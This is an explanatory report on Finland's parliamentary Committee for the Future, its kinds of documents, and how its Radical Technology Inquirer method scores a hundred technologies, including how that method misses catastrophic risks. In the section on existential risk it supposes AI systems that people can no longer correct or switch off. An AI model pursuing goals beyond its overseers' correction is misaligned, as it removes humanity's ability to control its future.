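# Finland's Committee for the Future on artificial intelligence and radical technologies

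## What the committee is and what its documents count for

The Committee for the Future (*tulevaisuusvaliokunta*) is a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament, the Eduskunta. Its 17 members are all members of Parliament. Their main jobs are to assess new technology and its effects on society, and to write Parliament's answer to the Government Report on the Future, a long-term report, now in two parts, that the government submits once every electoral term. Since 2013 the committee has published surveys, each covering a hundred emerging technologies, and it has held hearings and commissioned studies on artificial intelligence. Its latest answer to the government, which Parliament debated in May 2026, covers AI, food supply and irreversible changes in the climate, among many other subjects.

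### History, members and tasks

Parliament appointed the committee in 1993 as a temporary body. Finland was then in a severe recession that followed the collapse of the Soviet bloc, and many members wanted the government to look further ahead. In *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), the political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio give much of the credit to two members from Helsinki University of Technology, Eero Paloheimo of the Green League and Martti Tiuri of the National Coalition, who lobbied for the idea across party lines. Throughout the 1990s, some members argued that the existing committees could do their own long-term planning, and others disliked the idea of a permanent committee with no part in legislation or the budget. The powerful Constitutional Law Committee also opposed it. Parliament still made the committee permanent in 2000.

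Parties hold seats on the committee in proportion to their strength in Parliament, as they do on most other committees. In April 2026 the committee finished its answer to the first part of the current Report on the Future, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026). Sixteen people from eight parties, from the Left Alliance to the Finns Party, took part in the final decision. A month later the committee's deputy chair, Timo Harakka, told the full Parliament that the committee had not voted once in 32 years, according to the minutes in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). Every party present could therefore accept its texts, which gives them some authority but probably also makes them vaguer.

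Koskimaa and Raunio counted four clerks on the committee's staff, which is normal for a Finnish committee but few for an office that assesses technology. They put its research budget at around 70,000 euros a year, while the committee's own guide, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Valiokuntaopas* (2019), gives 92,000 euros a year for 2020 to 2022. Either sum will pay a few outside authors but not a research department, so the committee commissions most of its long studies.

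The guide also says that, besides the Report on the Future, the committee's remit covers statements to other committees, questions about the factors that shape the future, research into methods of studying the future, and the assessment of technology and its social effects. Technology has been a major part of the work since 1996. The committee has done little work on ordinary legislation. Koskimaa and Raunio found that only one of the 82 statements it gave to other committees between 2000 and 2018 dealt with a bill.

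Finnish procedure separates "parliamentary matters", which arrive from the government or another committee, from a committee's "own matters", which it chooses for itself. On its web page, Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, the committee describes its own projects as its most important work and the freedom to choose them as one of its strengths. However, it cannot put the results before the full Parliament. In June 2026 its secretariat asked the Speaker's Council to change this in a memo, Tulevaisuusvaliokunta's *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (2026). Two younger committees, for audit and for intelligence oversight, already have the right to initiate matters. According to the secretariat, which was arguing its own case, the full Parliament takes up the committee's business only six times in a four-year term. It holds an opening and a closing debate on each of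 three government reports, which are the two parts of the Report on the Future and a report on the United Nations' sustainable development goals. A survey of a hundred technologies comes to a vote only if the committee works its findings into its response to one of those reports.

### From a commissioned study to a resolution

The committee's name appears on texts of very different weight. Commissioned publications, which outside experts write and the committee publishes in its TuVJ series, carry the least, and their findings belong to those experts. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a page by the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes the technology surveys as a series of commissioned projects. But some of the survey material is the committee's own. The second full survey, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, names Linturi and Kuusi (2018) as its authors,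 yet Ville Vähämäki, the member of Parliament who chaired its steering group, explained in the preface that one section contains the committee's own report and another the methods and the technologies. The TuVJ series also includes seminar proceedings and collections of committee reports, so a reader cannot tell from the series letters who wrote a given page and has to check.

Expert testimony may carry considerable authority from the witness, but it does not commit the committee. For its April 2026 answer, the committee heard more than fifty people and took written evidence from others. Readers can easily mistake this testimony for the committee's own position, because about 25 of the document's 39 pages paraphrase what experts and other committees said. A sentence there about self-improving AI systems, for example, describes a witness's scenario. The committee gives its own views only near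 the end, where it lists the points it wants to stress on the basis of the hearings.

A committee statement (*lausunto*, TuVL) is an opinion that the committee adopts and sends to another committee. *Miten Suomessa säädetään laki* (2021), a guide to Finnish lawmaking from Sitra, the country's public innovation fund, explains that one committee prepares a report as the basis for Parliament's decision, and other committees may send that committee their statements. In 2016, for instance, the Committee for the Future gave the Audit Committee a statement on the government's annual report (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 4/2016 vp*, 2016). It was up to the Audit Committee to decide what to do with it.

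For the Report on the Future, the roles are reversed. The Committee for the Future writes the committee report (*mietintö*, TuVM), and other committees submit statements; seven did so for the 2026 answer. A committee report has two parts, the committee's reasons and a proposal for a decision. The reasons are the fullest account of what the committee thinks, but Parliament does not vote on each one. On 27 May 2026, Parliament approved the proposal, which consisted of eight numbered demands on the government.

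Each of those demands is a resolution (*ponsi*), not a law, and becomes Parliament's own once Parliament approves it. Koskimaa and Raunio describe resolutions as general instructions about what the government should focus on. The government must report every year on what it has done about them, and they stay in force, even through elections, until the committee retires them. Nothing the committee writes has more force than this unless someone turns it into a bill or a budget line.

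A forecast that the committee publishes in a study may not make it into a resolution. In 2025 the committee published a study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s. It forecast that robots that converse with people and learn by themselves will start to spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years, and will fundamentally transform society. The committee cites this forecast in the part of the April 2026 report where it speaks for itself, but it credits the study and uses the forecast as an example of how AI has its largest effects once engineers connect it to other technologies. None of the eight resolutions mentions robots. The closest one calls on the government to prepare better for the changes that AI brings, and for uncertainty and continual crises in general. It would therefore be fair to attribute the forecast to the study and to say that the committee thought it worth passing on,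 but not to attribute it to the Finnish Parliament.

Koskimaa and Raunio judged the committee's wider influence to be mostly indirect, through members who take what they learn there elsewhere. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and their study had once sat on the committee. Resolutions do not always reach their addressees. Krista Mikkonen, a Green member of the committee, told Parliament in May 2026 that some ministries had known nothing about the earlier resolutions.

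### Extreme, irreversible and existential risk

These three terms overlap, and people often use them loosely.

An extreme risk is a possible event or process that would kill or impoverish people on a very large scale, or disable a society's basic functions. For example, if a solar storm cut off electricity across Finland for several weeks in January, heating, water and hospitals would fail one after another, and many people could die. But engineers could rebuild the grid, and thirty years later the country might look much as it would have without the storm.

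An irreversible risk is the risk of a change, large or small, that nobody can undo on any timescale that matters to the people living with it. If a cold-loving insect dies out because its last habitats have become too warm, the loss is permanent, even though most people will never notice. Many of the large irreversible changes involve a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change speeds up by itself and may not be reversible.

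An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition matters for AI. If people handed the running of the world to AI systems that they could not later correct or switch off, and that pursued goals nobody would have chosen, billions of people might go on living but would have permanently lost control of their future. After the solar storm, other countries can send help and later generations can repair the damage, but in this case no one could do either.

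An existential catastrophe is both extreme and irreversible, but an event can be either one without the other. Emergency stocks, backup power and repair crews work well against a disaster from which a country can recover, but they do much less against an irreversible change, where nearly everything depends on preventing it or stopping it early.

The terms in the documents are a poor guide to which kind of risk a writer has in mind, so it is safer to go by the outcome described. The government's current report labels one of its four futures for security "existential insecurity", which could mean a nation's fear for its survival or something much worse. Other dangers appear in the report as "wild cards", surprising events that planners use to disturb or test a scenario, which range from an ice age in Europe to the disappearance of cash.

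### Four questions for each document

Four questions bring out how seriously a document treats outcomes of this kind:

1. Do the authors name a catastrophic or irreversible outcome?
2. Do they explain what would cause it?
3. Do they weigh how likely or how severe it would be?
4. Do they recommend action, and did the recommendation reach a resolution?

The answers to the four questions may differ because each takes a different kind of work. A workshop can list many wild cards in an afternoon. Explaining how one of them would come about takes a specialist, and estimating its likelihood takes someone willing to assign a number, or at least a rank, to something that may never have happened before. A resolution mostly takes agreement. The committee does not vote, so members from every party have to accept the wording, and Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that many resolutions may be general because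 of political compromise as well as the breadth of the subject. Members can agree on a resolution without anyone having estimated how large the danger is, and they may not pass one even when the danger is well explained.

In 2026, for example, experts told the committee that the government's report mentioned ecological tipping points but did not assess how likely they were or make their rapid, irreversible effects a main driver of its scenarios. In response, the committee held further hearings. Janne Hukkinen, an emeritus professor of environmental policy, presented three scenarios and explained their causes. In one, meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salty surface water of the North Atlantic, so the water sinks less readily and the current that carries heat north slows down or stops. Other experts described how the scenarios would affect food production and health care in Finland. Parliament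 then told the government, in a resolution, to take account of the adaptation that different ecological crises would require when it secures the food supply and other critical functions.

That is a good result on naming, explaining and acting. But the Committee for the Future's April report records that the scenarios included no quantitative estimates of risk. The committee wrote in its reasons that the government's report would be more useful if it assessed likelihoods more systematically, but it did not include that request in any of its eight resolutions.

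## How the committee's method scores a hundred technologies

The committee's surveys of a hundred technologies all use a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI). Its makers collect news about science and technology, sort it by technology, and give each technology points for how much it could change twenty functions of society over about twenty years. The journal article *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä, Kuusi and Vähämäki, 2022) describes the steps used for the 2018 survey.

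All four authors helped to design the method or have used it. Risto Linturi, a futurist who works for companies and for Parliament, and Osmo Kuusi, who has advised the committee or done research for it since 1999, developed it and set the scores. Maria Höyssä has been the committee's senior adviser since 2017. Ville Vähämäki is the member of Parliament who chaired the steering group for the 2018 survey, and he was a deputy member of the committee when the article came out. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist 2015), the English edition of the first survey, credits him with the original idea for the tool. The 2022 article states that Vähämäki took part as an independent expert, and that the committee paid for the method but did not influence the data or the analysis. It also discloses that he and Höyssä helped to draft committee statements that used the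 results. The article is therefore a good source on how the method works, but a weaker one on its effectiveness.

### From news to a hundred technologies

The raw material comes from a Finnish social media group. During work on the 2018 survey, the group had up to 2,600 members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 read it actively in a given month. Each thread has to open with a link to a report of a breakthrough, or of a major advance in an older technology, that could radically affect at least one function of society. Members started 40 to 60 threads a month and discussed the possible consequences in the comments. The authors picked about 1,600 links suggested by 213 people, only 26 of them women. The links came from around 400 outlets, and almost all were in English. The authors often preferred popular science to the original papers because it is easier to access and read, and they checked the facts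 where they thought it necessary.

They sorted the links into ten broad groups and then into a hundred "anticipated radical technologies". Each of these is a bundle of technical solutions that serve the same function or face the same bottleneck. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity but face different obstacles, so they count as two technologies. Driverless cars count as one, but several of their components also count separately because they have other uses. To get on the list, a technology needs a recent research breakthrough or clear signs that it is spreading in the market. It also needs a well-defined function, a chance of being mature and influential by 2037, and possible effects that the authors can recognise from reliable science news or workshops.

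The authors chose one hundred categories because a round number is easy to communicate. That number also let them place nearly every find, and the rest go into a 101st category. They chose a twenty-year period because it gives Parliament and the government time to plan and carry out new laws and public investments. They also cite research suggesting that new technical ideas realise much of their potential within twenty years of the first patent.

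### Twenty networks and their regimes

A "value-producing network" consists of all the people and organisations that help meet one need, such as moving goods. Linturi began with an intuitive list of needs and compared it with industrial classifications and directories like the Yellow Pages. He sorted each type of organisation by the need it mainly serves, placing the church, for instance, under meaning in life. When no network fitted, he added one, and he stopped when every type of organisation had a place. The authors also checked the list against eight dimensions of well-being from an international commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

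Every network has a main goal, along with values that affect how people want to reach it, such as cost and accuracy in logistics. It also has an established regime, which is how people reach the goal today with mature technology, and a challenger regime, which is another way to reach it that the new technologies could make possible. The authors expect the two regimes to coexist by 2037.

| Network | Established regime | Challenger regime |
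|---|---|---|
| 1. Passenger transport | Private cars with drivers, public transport | Driverless transport as a service |
| 2. Logistics | Vehicles with drivers, repetitive automated loading | Driverless transport, smart loading robots |
| 3. Manufacturing of goods | Centralised, repetitive production | Decentralised production by robots |
| 4. Sustenance | Agriculture, food industry, distribution channels | Urban farming, local food preparation by robots |
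| 5. Energy supply | Centralised and fossil sources | Decentralised renewable sources, storage |
| 6. Materials | Mining, energy-heavy processing | Circular economy, renewable materials |
| 7. Built environment | Traditional construction and maintenance | Construction and maintenance by robots |
| 8. Exchange | Brands, physical shops, hierarchies | Reputation economy, online and peer-to-peer trade |
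| 9. Remote impact | Telephone, television, internet, social media | Virtual and augmented reality, avatars, remote control |
| 10. Automation of work | Centralised automation, machines that people steer | Decentralised robots using AI and crowdsourcing |
| 11. Work and income | Specialised, salaried jobs | Cooperation, self-sufficiency, micro-entrepreneurs |
| 12. Health care | Health care system, general recommendations | Self-diagnosis, gamification, individual nutrition |
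| 13. Redressing disabilities | Institutional and family care, cheap aids | Robotics, AI, avatars, artificial organs |
| 14. Acquiring information | Certified research, reports, news | AI, crowdsourcing, personal instruments |
| 15. Proficiency and its proof | Schools, qualifications, learning on the job | Independent learning, AI, demonstrations of skill |
| 16. Producing experiences | Mass entertainment, tourism | Games, shared virtual reality, AI |
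| 17. Safety and security | Material safety, social security | Decentralised, individual and crowdsourced security |
| 18. Collaboration and trust | Guarantees from authorities, brands and hierarchies | Trust between peers through platforms and transparency |
| 19. Existential meaning | Work, position, social network | Achievements, likes, participation, communities |
| 20. Power structures | Regional and opaque power | Power organised by subject matter, independent of location |

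"Remote impact" means acting on things and events from a distance. "Existential meaning" refers to whether people find their lives meaningful, not to existential risk. Consensus was strong on the likely challenger for most networks. Food had several credible challengers, including fully robotised farming in the countryside. The authors chose local production because it differed most clearly from what exists now.

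### The two scales

Each technology gets one maturity level, from 1 to 7:

1. A research team from a reliable institute has published a theoretical model showing that the key principle can work.
2. Credible laboratory tests have confirmed the principle in the relevant area of application, and the research groups have funding.
3. A laboratory prototype does what it needs to do, but its cost or durability is still a problem.
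4. A working prototype meets the requirements for commercial production, and offers more benefits or lower costs than earlier solutions.
5. Several well-funded companies are competing to develop a production version, or one such version is nearly finished and investors have put up money to launch production.
6. Producers are delivering growing numbers of products to customers, and prices should fall considerably.
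7. Competing products are on the market, demand is rising, and companies, customers or venture capitalists are financing further growth.

The authors looked at existing scales, including NASA's technology readiness levels, but thought they gave too little weight to research interest, market interest and funding.

The impact scale needs a judgement for every pairing of a technology with a network, which makes 2,000 in all. For each pairing the authors first wrote a short statement, which they call a weak signal, about what the technology might do there. The statement for speech recognition in logistics, for example, was that a delivery robot could talk to customers and act as a shop. Linturi and Kuusi then gave each statement one of six values:

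| Points | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0 | No tangible evidence that the technology matters to the network |
| 1 | Concrete benefits that make the technology worth using for the stated purpose |
| 3 | A tangible impact on the network's goal, on average €2–20 or 1–10 hours per person per year |
| 5 | A significant impact, on average €20–200 or 10–100 hours per person per year |
| 10 | The technology is one possible way of enabling the challenger regime, and could have an impact of more than €200 per person per year or affect the everyday life of at least one person in ten every week |
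| 20 | The challenger regime cannot do without the technology, and the impact passes the same threshold as for 10 points |

The money and time figures are averages for developed countries. If the two give different scores, the scorers use the higher one. For robotic legs, for example, they would estimate either the economic value or how many people would use them in 2037 and for how long. The authors call the criteria relatively loose.

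### From points to a ranking

To get the total, the authors add up a technology's points over the twenty networks and multiply the sum by its maturity:

*total = maturity × (points in network 1 + points in network 2 + … + points in network 20)*

The highest possible total is therefore 7 × 400, or 2,800. The technology that came first in 2018, neural networks and deep learning, had these scores:

| Points each | Networks | Subtotal |
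|---|---|---|
| 20 | Automation of work; work and income; acquiring information; power structures | 80 |
| 10 | Passenger transport; logistics; sustenance; exchange; health care; proficiency and its proof; producing experiences | 70 |
| 5 | Manufacturing of goods; built environment; remote impact; redressing disabilities; safety and security; collaboration and trust; existential meaning | 35 |
| 3 | Energy supply; materials | 6 |
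| | **Sum** | **191** |

Its maturity was 5, so its total was 191 × 5 = 955. Driverless cars and trucks came second with 134 × 5 = 670. "AI performing local work on global basis" had 159 points, more than driverless cars, but its maturity was only 4, so it came fourth with a total of 636.

Broad usefulness counts for more than a large effect in one place. Cloud computing got 57 points, mostly from small scores in many networks, and with a maturity of 7 it reached 399. Curing and preventing dementia got the full 20 points in health care and 10 in existential meaning, but little elsewhere. With 44 points and a maturity of 3, it reached 132. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues intended this result and designed the scoring with the internet of 1993 in mind. Nobody at the time could have shown that any one network depended on the internet, but it would have scored between 1 and 5 points in most networks,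 enough in total to put it high on the list. The researchers also argue that research money goes to technologies with possible uses in many markets, so they read the sum of the points as a sign of how much support a technology will attract.

The total is not an estimate of benefit in euros. A move from 3 to 5 points represents about a tenfold increase in impact, a scale the authors call strongly logarithmic. Two scores of 3 total more than a single 5, but together they represent at most €40 per person per year, while the 5 may represent €200. A technology with 1 point in every network gets the same total as one that is indispensable to a single challenger regime and irrelevant everywhere else.

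There is some evidence that the totals predict which technologies will mature. In a follow-up study for Parliament in 2016, Linturi found that the 25 technologies with the highest scores in 2013 had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25, though there were some clear misses. The authors suggest that demand from many industries sustains funding, but they have not tested this. Linturi also did the check himself, and it covered technical progress, which is easier to predict than a technology's effects on society.

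### What changed after 2013

The first survey used the same points from 1 to 20 for impact, but a different multiplier. Vasamo (2015), in *The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation*, lists five factors:

- the technology's expected maturity in 2020–2030 (1 to 4);
- its scientific promise (0 to 2);
- research and development on the global market (0 or 1);
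- Finnish competence (0 or 1);
- Finnish access to customers in the relevant markets (0 to 3).

The evaluators added these up, with extra weight for maturity, and multiplied the result by the sum of the impact points. They then gave the top 25 technologies four stars, the next 25 three stars, and so on.

The 2018 formula has no factors specific to Finland, so a technology no longer ranks higher because Finnish companies already have customers for it. Research interest and funding, previously separate factors, are now among the criteria for the new maturity levels. The original model had one layer for knowledge of export customers and another for basic science. In slides from April, Linturi (2018) instead put expert discussions and some 2,000 background articles at the base of the model.

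The networks changed as well. Many of the 2013 names contained the expected answer, such as "automation of passenger vehicle traffic" or "virtualisation of retail trade and services". The 2018 report named each network after the need and described the established and challenger regimes separately, including who gains from the present arrangement and who would gain from the new one. It took the idea of regimes from research on how societies move from one technical system to another, to give the transformations a theoretical basis. It also expanded the crowdsourcing, because the small group behind the first list had too narrow a view of a very fragmented field.

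The authors still think the two surveys are similar enough to compare network by network. They multiply the logarithm of the ratio between the 2018 and 2013 totals by ten, which gives 6.7 for passenger transport and 0.8 for redressing disabilities. The total for passenger transport grew to about 4.7 times its 2013 level, and the total for disabilities to about 1.2 times. The multiplier changed between the surveys, so the order of the networks is probably more reliable than the size of the growth.

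### Who sets the scores

The scores depend heavily on two people. Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist describe the 2013 impact scores as "ad hoc judgments of four evaluators". In 2018, Linturi and Kuusi did the scoring. The social media group and expert panels reviewed their preliminary scores, and 88 experts took part in twelve workshops, but Linturi and Kuusi made the final decisions.

The authors call this the first of the method's four limitations, and their defence is reasonable. A score of 5 should mean the same in health care as in logistics, but nobody is an expert in all twenty networks, and separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn about each other's fields. The authors concede that any single score may be inaccurate, but consider the scores good enough for comparing technologies. They also write that others could in principle replicate the study, since the links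 and criteria are open. However, they report no test in which two people scored the same pairings independently, so it is hard to know how much the list would change with other scorers.

The other three limitations are simplifications. Each technology has only one maturity level, although augmented reality glasses, for example, are much closer to being ready for maintenance work than for entertainment. The authors do not trace how technologies and networks affect each other step by step between 2018 and 2037. The method is also coarse because it covers everything, especially in its assumption that the needs behind the networks will stay the same. In 2022 the authors rejected suggestions that AI could do the scoring because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs. But EPTA reports that the committee's latest survey used generative AI in most steps.

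Vasamo's review of the 2013 version was mostly favourable, and its criticisms concern who takes part. A discussion in Finnish on Facebook shuts out experts who do not speak the language or have no account, and people who post under their own names tend to produce less varied ideas than anonymous contributors. A completely open search may also miss whole fields that nobody in the group cares about. She suggested adding appointed technology scouts, a structured panel of experts, and decision-makers. Vasamo had ties to the project, having edited the English edition of the survey with Kuusi, who had co-written the quality criteria she applied. Toni Ahlqvist, a co-author of the first survey, later used the 2018 material in a separate study of the tensions between new technologies and social structures (Ahlqvist, in *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja*).

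### Where an extreme risk would show

Vasamo did not ask how the scoring handles a catastrophe. It handles one badly, for several separate reasons.

The points do not separate benefit from harm. There are no negative scores, so a harmful use either adds points or is not counted. In logistics, power lasers and ray guns got 1 point because ray guns can "efficiently disturb traffic", and the authors note that most people would consider some of their examples negative. DNA reading and writing got 10 points in safety and security, but the score does not show whether the technology would make dangerous viruses faster to detect or easier to make. Counting harmful uses this way makes some sense for predicting which technologies will attract money, since armies also pay for research, but less if members of Parliament read the list as a ranking of opportunities, as the title of the first survey encouraged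 them to do.

The scale also does not measure how far an effect exceeds €200 per person per year. An effect worth €300 a year and the collapse of the whole economy are both simply above that threshold, where a technology gets 10 or 20 points depending only on whether the challenger regime can do without it.

The method also does not score probability separately. Scorers judge what a mature technology could do, and its maturity level serves as a proxy for the chance that it will get that far. In theory, they could account for a small chance of disaster by multiplying the loss by its probability. Suppose a government values preventing one death at €4 million. A technology with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would then cost €400 per person per year, even without counting future generations, which is above the highest threshold. A sum of expected changes can therefore include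 a small chance of a very large loss if someone estimates the chance and puts a price on the loss, but the RTI instructions call for neither. They reserve 10 and 20 points for technologies that help to bring about a challenger regime, so a technology that was only dangerous should get no more than 5. Scorers also cannot measure a disaster that has not yet happened by counting users' hours.

The example below combines these effects. Its two technologies are not on the committee's list, and all the scores are invented. The first is a cheap printed label that changes colour when food or medicine has spoiled. The second is a desktop machine that makes vaccines to order from a digital file, but a skilled user could also misuse it to make a contagious virus.

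| | Freshness label (invented) | Vaccine printer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sustenance | 10 | 5 |
| Logistics | 10 | 0 |
| Exchange | 10 | 0 |
| Health care | 5 | 10 |
| Manufacturing of goods | 5 | 10 |
| Remote impact | 0 | 10 |
| Acquiring information | 5 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 5 |
| Materials | 0 | 5 |
| Automation of work | 0 | 5 |
| The other ten networks | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 50 | 50 |
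| Maturity | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **250** | **250** |
| Worst case | A faulty batch makes thousands of people ill, and the manufacturer recalls it | An engineered pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people |

The two technologies tie. If a scorer noticed the danger and raised the printer's safety and security score from 5 to 10, the printer's total would rise to 275 and it would look more promising than the label. A separate column for the worst plausible outcome would distinguish the two without changing the rest of the method.

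The scorers estimate yearly effects around 2037, so a one-year loss and a permanent loss can get the same points. A technology that will become dangerous only in the 2040s may not make the list. Multiplying points by maturity also pushes early technologies down the ranking. A technology with 150 points scores 150 at maturity level 1 and 1,050 at level 7, but by level 7 competing products are on sale, and preventing irreversible harm is much harder than it would have been when the technology was still in the laboratory.

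The method also has no network with the natural world as its main goal, although the Stiglitz commission's list includes the present and future state of the environment. In the materials network, for example, low environmental harm can count only as one of the values that shape how people meet the need. None of the twenty networks covers the survival of a society or of humanity. The closest is safety and security, whose goal is freedom from external threats and the chance to pursue one's own aims under predictable rules. The authors added a hypothetical network called "Wasteland" for needs that do not exist yet, such as digitising human consciousness and living on Mars, but gave it no scores.

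The way the method defines its regimes may leave a bigger gap than any missing network. By definition, both the established and the challenger regime meet the need. People get their food either from farms and shops or from urban farms and robots, and there is no third regime in which they do not get enough. The method also excludes indirect effects and scores one technology in one network at a time, so the table has no cell for a danger that arises only when people combine two technologies or when one failure sets off another.

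Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues leave it to politicians to judge whether a given transformation is good or bad and decide whether they want it. For each network, the 2018 survey gives the scores and describes in prose the possible benefits and threats, obstacles and policy recommendations. In *Towards a better future*, Linturi (2021) used the method to examine how technology could help or hinder the United Nations' sustainable development goals. He first described each challenger regime as if it had become normal and well regulated without serious problems. He then went through the goals one by one, using a qualitative questionnaire instead of points to look for threats and conflicts.

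The authors were surprised to find that by 2018 all twenty networks had a plausible challenger, and they called this alarming. They asked whether institutions could keep up with so much change at once, and recalled older theories in which a political, military or economic crisis precedes every radical transformation. This was their greatest worry, but the scores don't show it, because they rank technologies one by one and the danger comes from all of them together.

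## What the surveys of 2013 to 2021 said about benefits and dangers

Open data and big data ranked first in the 2013 survey. This category covers public records that anyone may reuse and data collections too large for ordinary software. In 2018, neural networks and deep learning, the techniques behind most of today's AI, ranked first. The Committee for the Future noted the change in its April 2026 report and wrote that these technologies had turned into AI over time. The surveys also contain forecasts that readers can now check, and warnings about weapons, surveillance and the failure of whole systems.

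### From big data to neural networks

In 2013, Linturi and colleagues gave 25 technologies four stars, the top mark. These included cloud computing, self-driving cars, 3D printing, augmented reality glasses, cheap solar energy, fast-charging batteries, electronic money and online schools. Several were health technologies, including complete DNA sequencing, chips that diagnose diseases quickly and drugs that prevent dementia. The technologies with one star included quantum computers, small nuclear reactors, laser weapons, "cyber insects" and trains that run in vacuum tubes.

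None of the hundred entries has "artificial intelligence" in its name. Machine learning was on the list as separate applications. Speech recognition and translation, pattern recognition, the recognition of people and the recognition of emotions each had an entry with three stars, and predictive analytics had one with two. In 2018 Linturi and Kuusi gave the technique behind these applications its own category. The scoring favours breadth, so a general technique will usually outrank its separate applications. Part of AI's rise between the two surveys therefore comes from the change in categories.

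The rest of the rise was real, and there were early signs of it. Linturi and colleagues mention that Skype and Microsoft had used neural networks to cut speech recognition errors by more than 30 per cent. But they discussed this as an advance in translation, and concluded that people might be able to chat across languages by 2030. They left readers in 2015 to work out for themselves that the same technique might work on almost anything else.

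Other technologies fell in the ratings. Drugs that prevent dementia had four stars in 2013, but the corresponding entry in 2018 had a total of only 132. The 2013 survey rated existing drugs, which it described as inefficient, as a growing market and better ones as prototypes, while the 2018 survey rated the whole field as laboratory prototypes.

Artificial intelligence appeared under that name in the committee's reports by 2015, slightly earlier than the 2016 date that Tulevaisuusvaliokunta gives. The English edition of the first survey, which the committee published in 2015, names it in the entry on continuous health monitoring as one of several fields whose progress lay behind a $10 million competition for a portable diagnostic device. The editors updated the technology descriptions for that edition, so the term may not have been in the Finnish original of 2013.

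AI had become a subject in its own right by 2016, when *Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi, 2016), an interim review of progress since the first survey, gave AI and algorithmic reasoning their own section. The section takes up six pages of a chapter of about ninety, compared with nine for materials, twelve for biotechnology and fourteen for energy.

### How the forecasts turned out

Each of the hundred technologies on the 2013 list had to look likely to reach consumers or other users by 2020 and to have vast effects by 2030. Laboratory-grown meat met the first deadline when Singapore approved the sale of cultured chicken in December 2020. Vacuum trains missed it, and Hyperloop One, the best-known company in that field, closed at the end of 2023 without building a passenger line.

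The forecast for driverless cars was wrong about the date but largely right about the technology. Linturi and colleagues reported that experts and manufacturers expected driverless traffic to be ready for mass production by 2020. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. As of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The larger change described in the survey has not happened, and Finns still mostly own and drive their cars. Linturi and colleagues calculated that about a million shared robot cars could replace Finland's nearly three million private ones and reach anyone's door within three minutes, even in rush hour.

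The forecast that speakers of the main languages might be able to chat online in their own languages by 2030 was too cautious. In late 2014, Microsoft released a preview of a tool that did this for speech, and ordinary phones now do it for dozens of languages.

Two of the medical forecasts were too hopeful. The survey said that drugs against ageing might be available before 2020, although they might also promote cancer. No regulator had approved one for people by then. It also said that most people in countries like Finland would probably have had their whole genome sequenced by 2030. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, having fallen from about $1,000 to a few hundred dollars or less. But hospitals sequence patients' genomes only for medical reasons, and no country is close to sequencing most of its population. The survey was more accurate about the technology than about how health services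 would use it.

The forecast of home testing came true through a pandemic, which the survey had not considered and which none of its twenty accounts of threats mentions. Linturi and colleagues described a visit to the doctor in the 2020s. The patient looks up the symptoms online, discusses them with a doctor, does a cheap test at home and then meets the doctor again, in person or over the internet. They expected the change to be slow, because of the risk of wrong diagnoses and disputes over who would be liable for them. Remote work also had four stars, but employers had little reason to care how long their staff spent commuting. Within about two years of the arrival of COVID-19, much of the population of Europe had worked or studied from home and tested themselves there for the virus.

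Many other forecasts are hard to judge as right or wrong. The authors often wrote that something "might" happen or was "possible". For markets that already existed, they gave growth rates in wide bands. "High" growth meant that a market would be two to eight times its 2014 size by 2030. Twelve of the first seventeen entries have this rating, including DNA sequencing, brain implants, synthetic cartilage and online schools, so it does not help a reader much in choosing between them.

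In his foreword to the 2016 review, Ville Vähämäki, the member of Parliament behind the method, called it one of the best in the world, if not the best, at anticipating technology, and said its forecasting success was the review's key result. The evidence for that success was Linturi's finding that the technologies with the highest scores had progressed fastest. Vähämäki also argued that his earlier claim that the first survey was unique must be right, because nobody who discussed the survey had objected. That is weak evidence, since few readers of a Finnish parliamentary study would have looked for a comparable one.

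Linturi was more cautious about the raw material. By February 2016 the Facebook group had 1,660 members, and 132 people had supplied the links he used, about a thousand in all. When he checked what had happened to the original hundred technologies, he found advances the group had missed and whole fast-moving subjects that no member was following. Some changes, such as a crowdsourcing service gaining users, become news only once they are already important. He concluded that the group's material needed support from analysis and expert surveys.

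The same weakness matters for extreme risks. News reports may well present laboratory work that makes a virus easier to build as a success for medicine, and they do not cover accidents that have not happened. Linturi did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from a method that starts from reports of breakthroughs.

### The dangers named in 2013

The 2013 survey covered dangers separately for each network. Most of the twenty descriptions use the same headings: the present situation and its costs, the new way of operating and its savings, the maturity of the technology, the difficulties of the transition, legal and structural barriers, and the threats of the new technology.

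The surveys often give figures, though debatable ones, for the savings, but none of the twenty accounts of threats estimates what the harm would cost or how likely it is. For passenger transport, Linturi and colleagues estimated savings of €10–20 billion a year in Finland. Vehicles cost about €20 billion a year, and shared robot cars would cut that by a third. Collisions cost about another €2 billion, and technical faults cause only a tenth of them, so most of that money could be saved too. These two savings come to about €8.5 billion. Most of the rest must be the value of the 700 million hours a year that people spend driving.

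The table gives seven of the twenty, with the response that the authors proposed, if any.

| Network in 2013 | Threat | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger traffic | More traffic, vandalism, terrorism | Regulation and preparation by society |
| Commodity transport | One chain of events disables society's central functions | Design systems so that failures stay local |
| Manufacturing close to the customer | People print harmful objects, dangerous substances and biomaterials | None |
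| Local or functional food | Small setbacks revive public fear of genetic modification | Scientific comparison with conventional crops |
| National defence and antiterrorism | Robots deliver biological and chemical weapons of mass destruction | Rethink the nature and means of defence |
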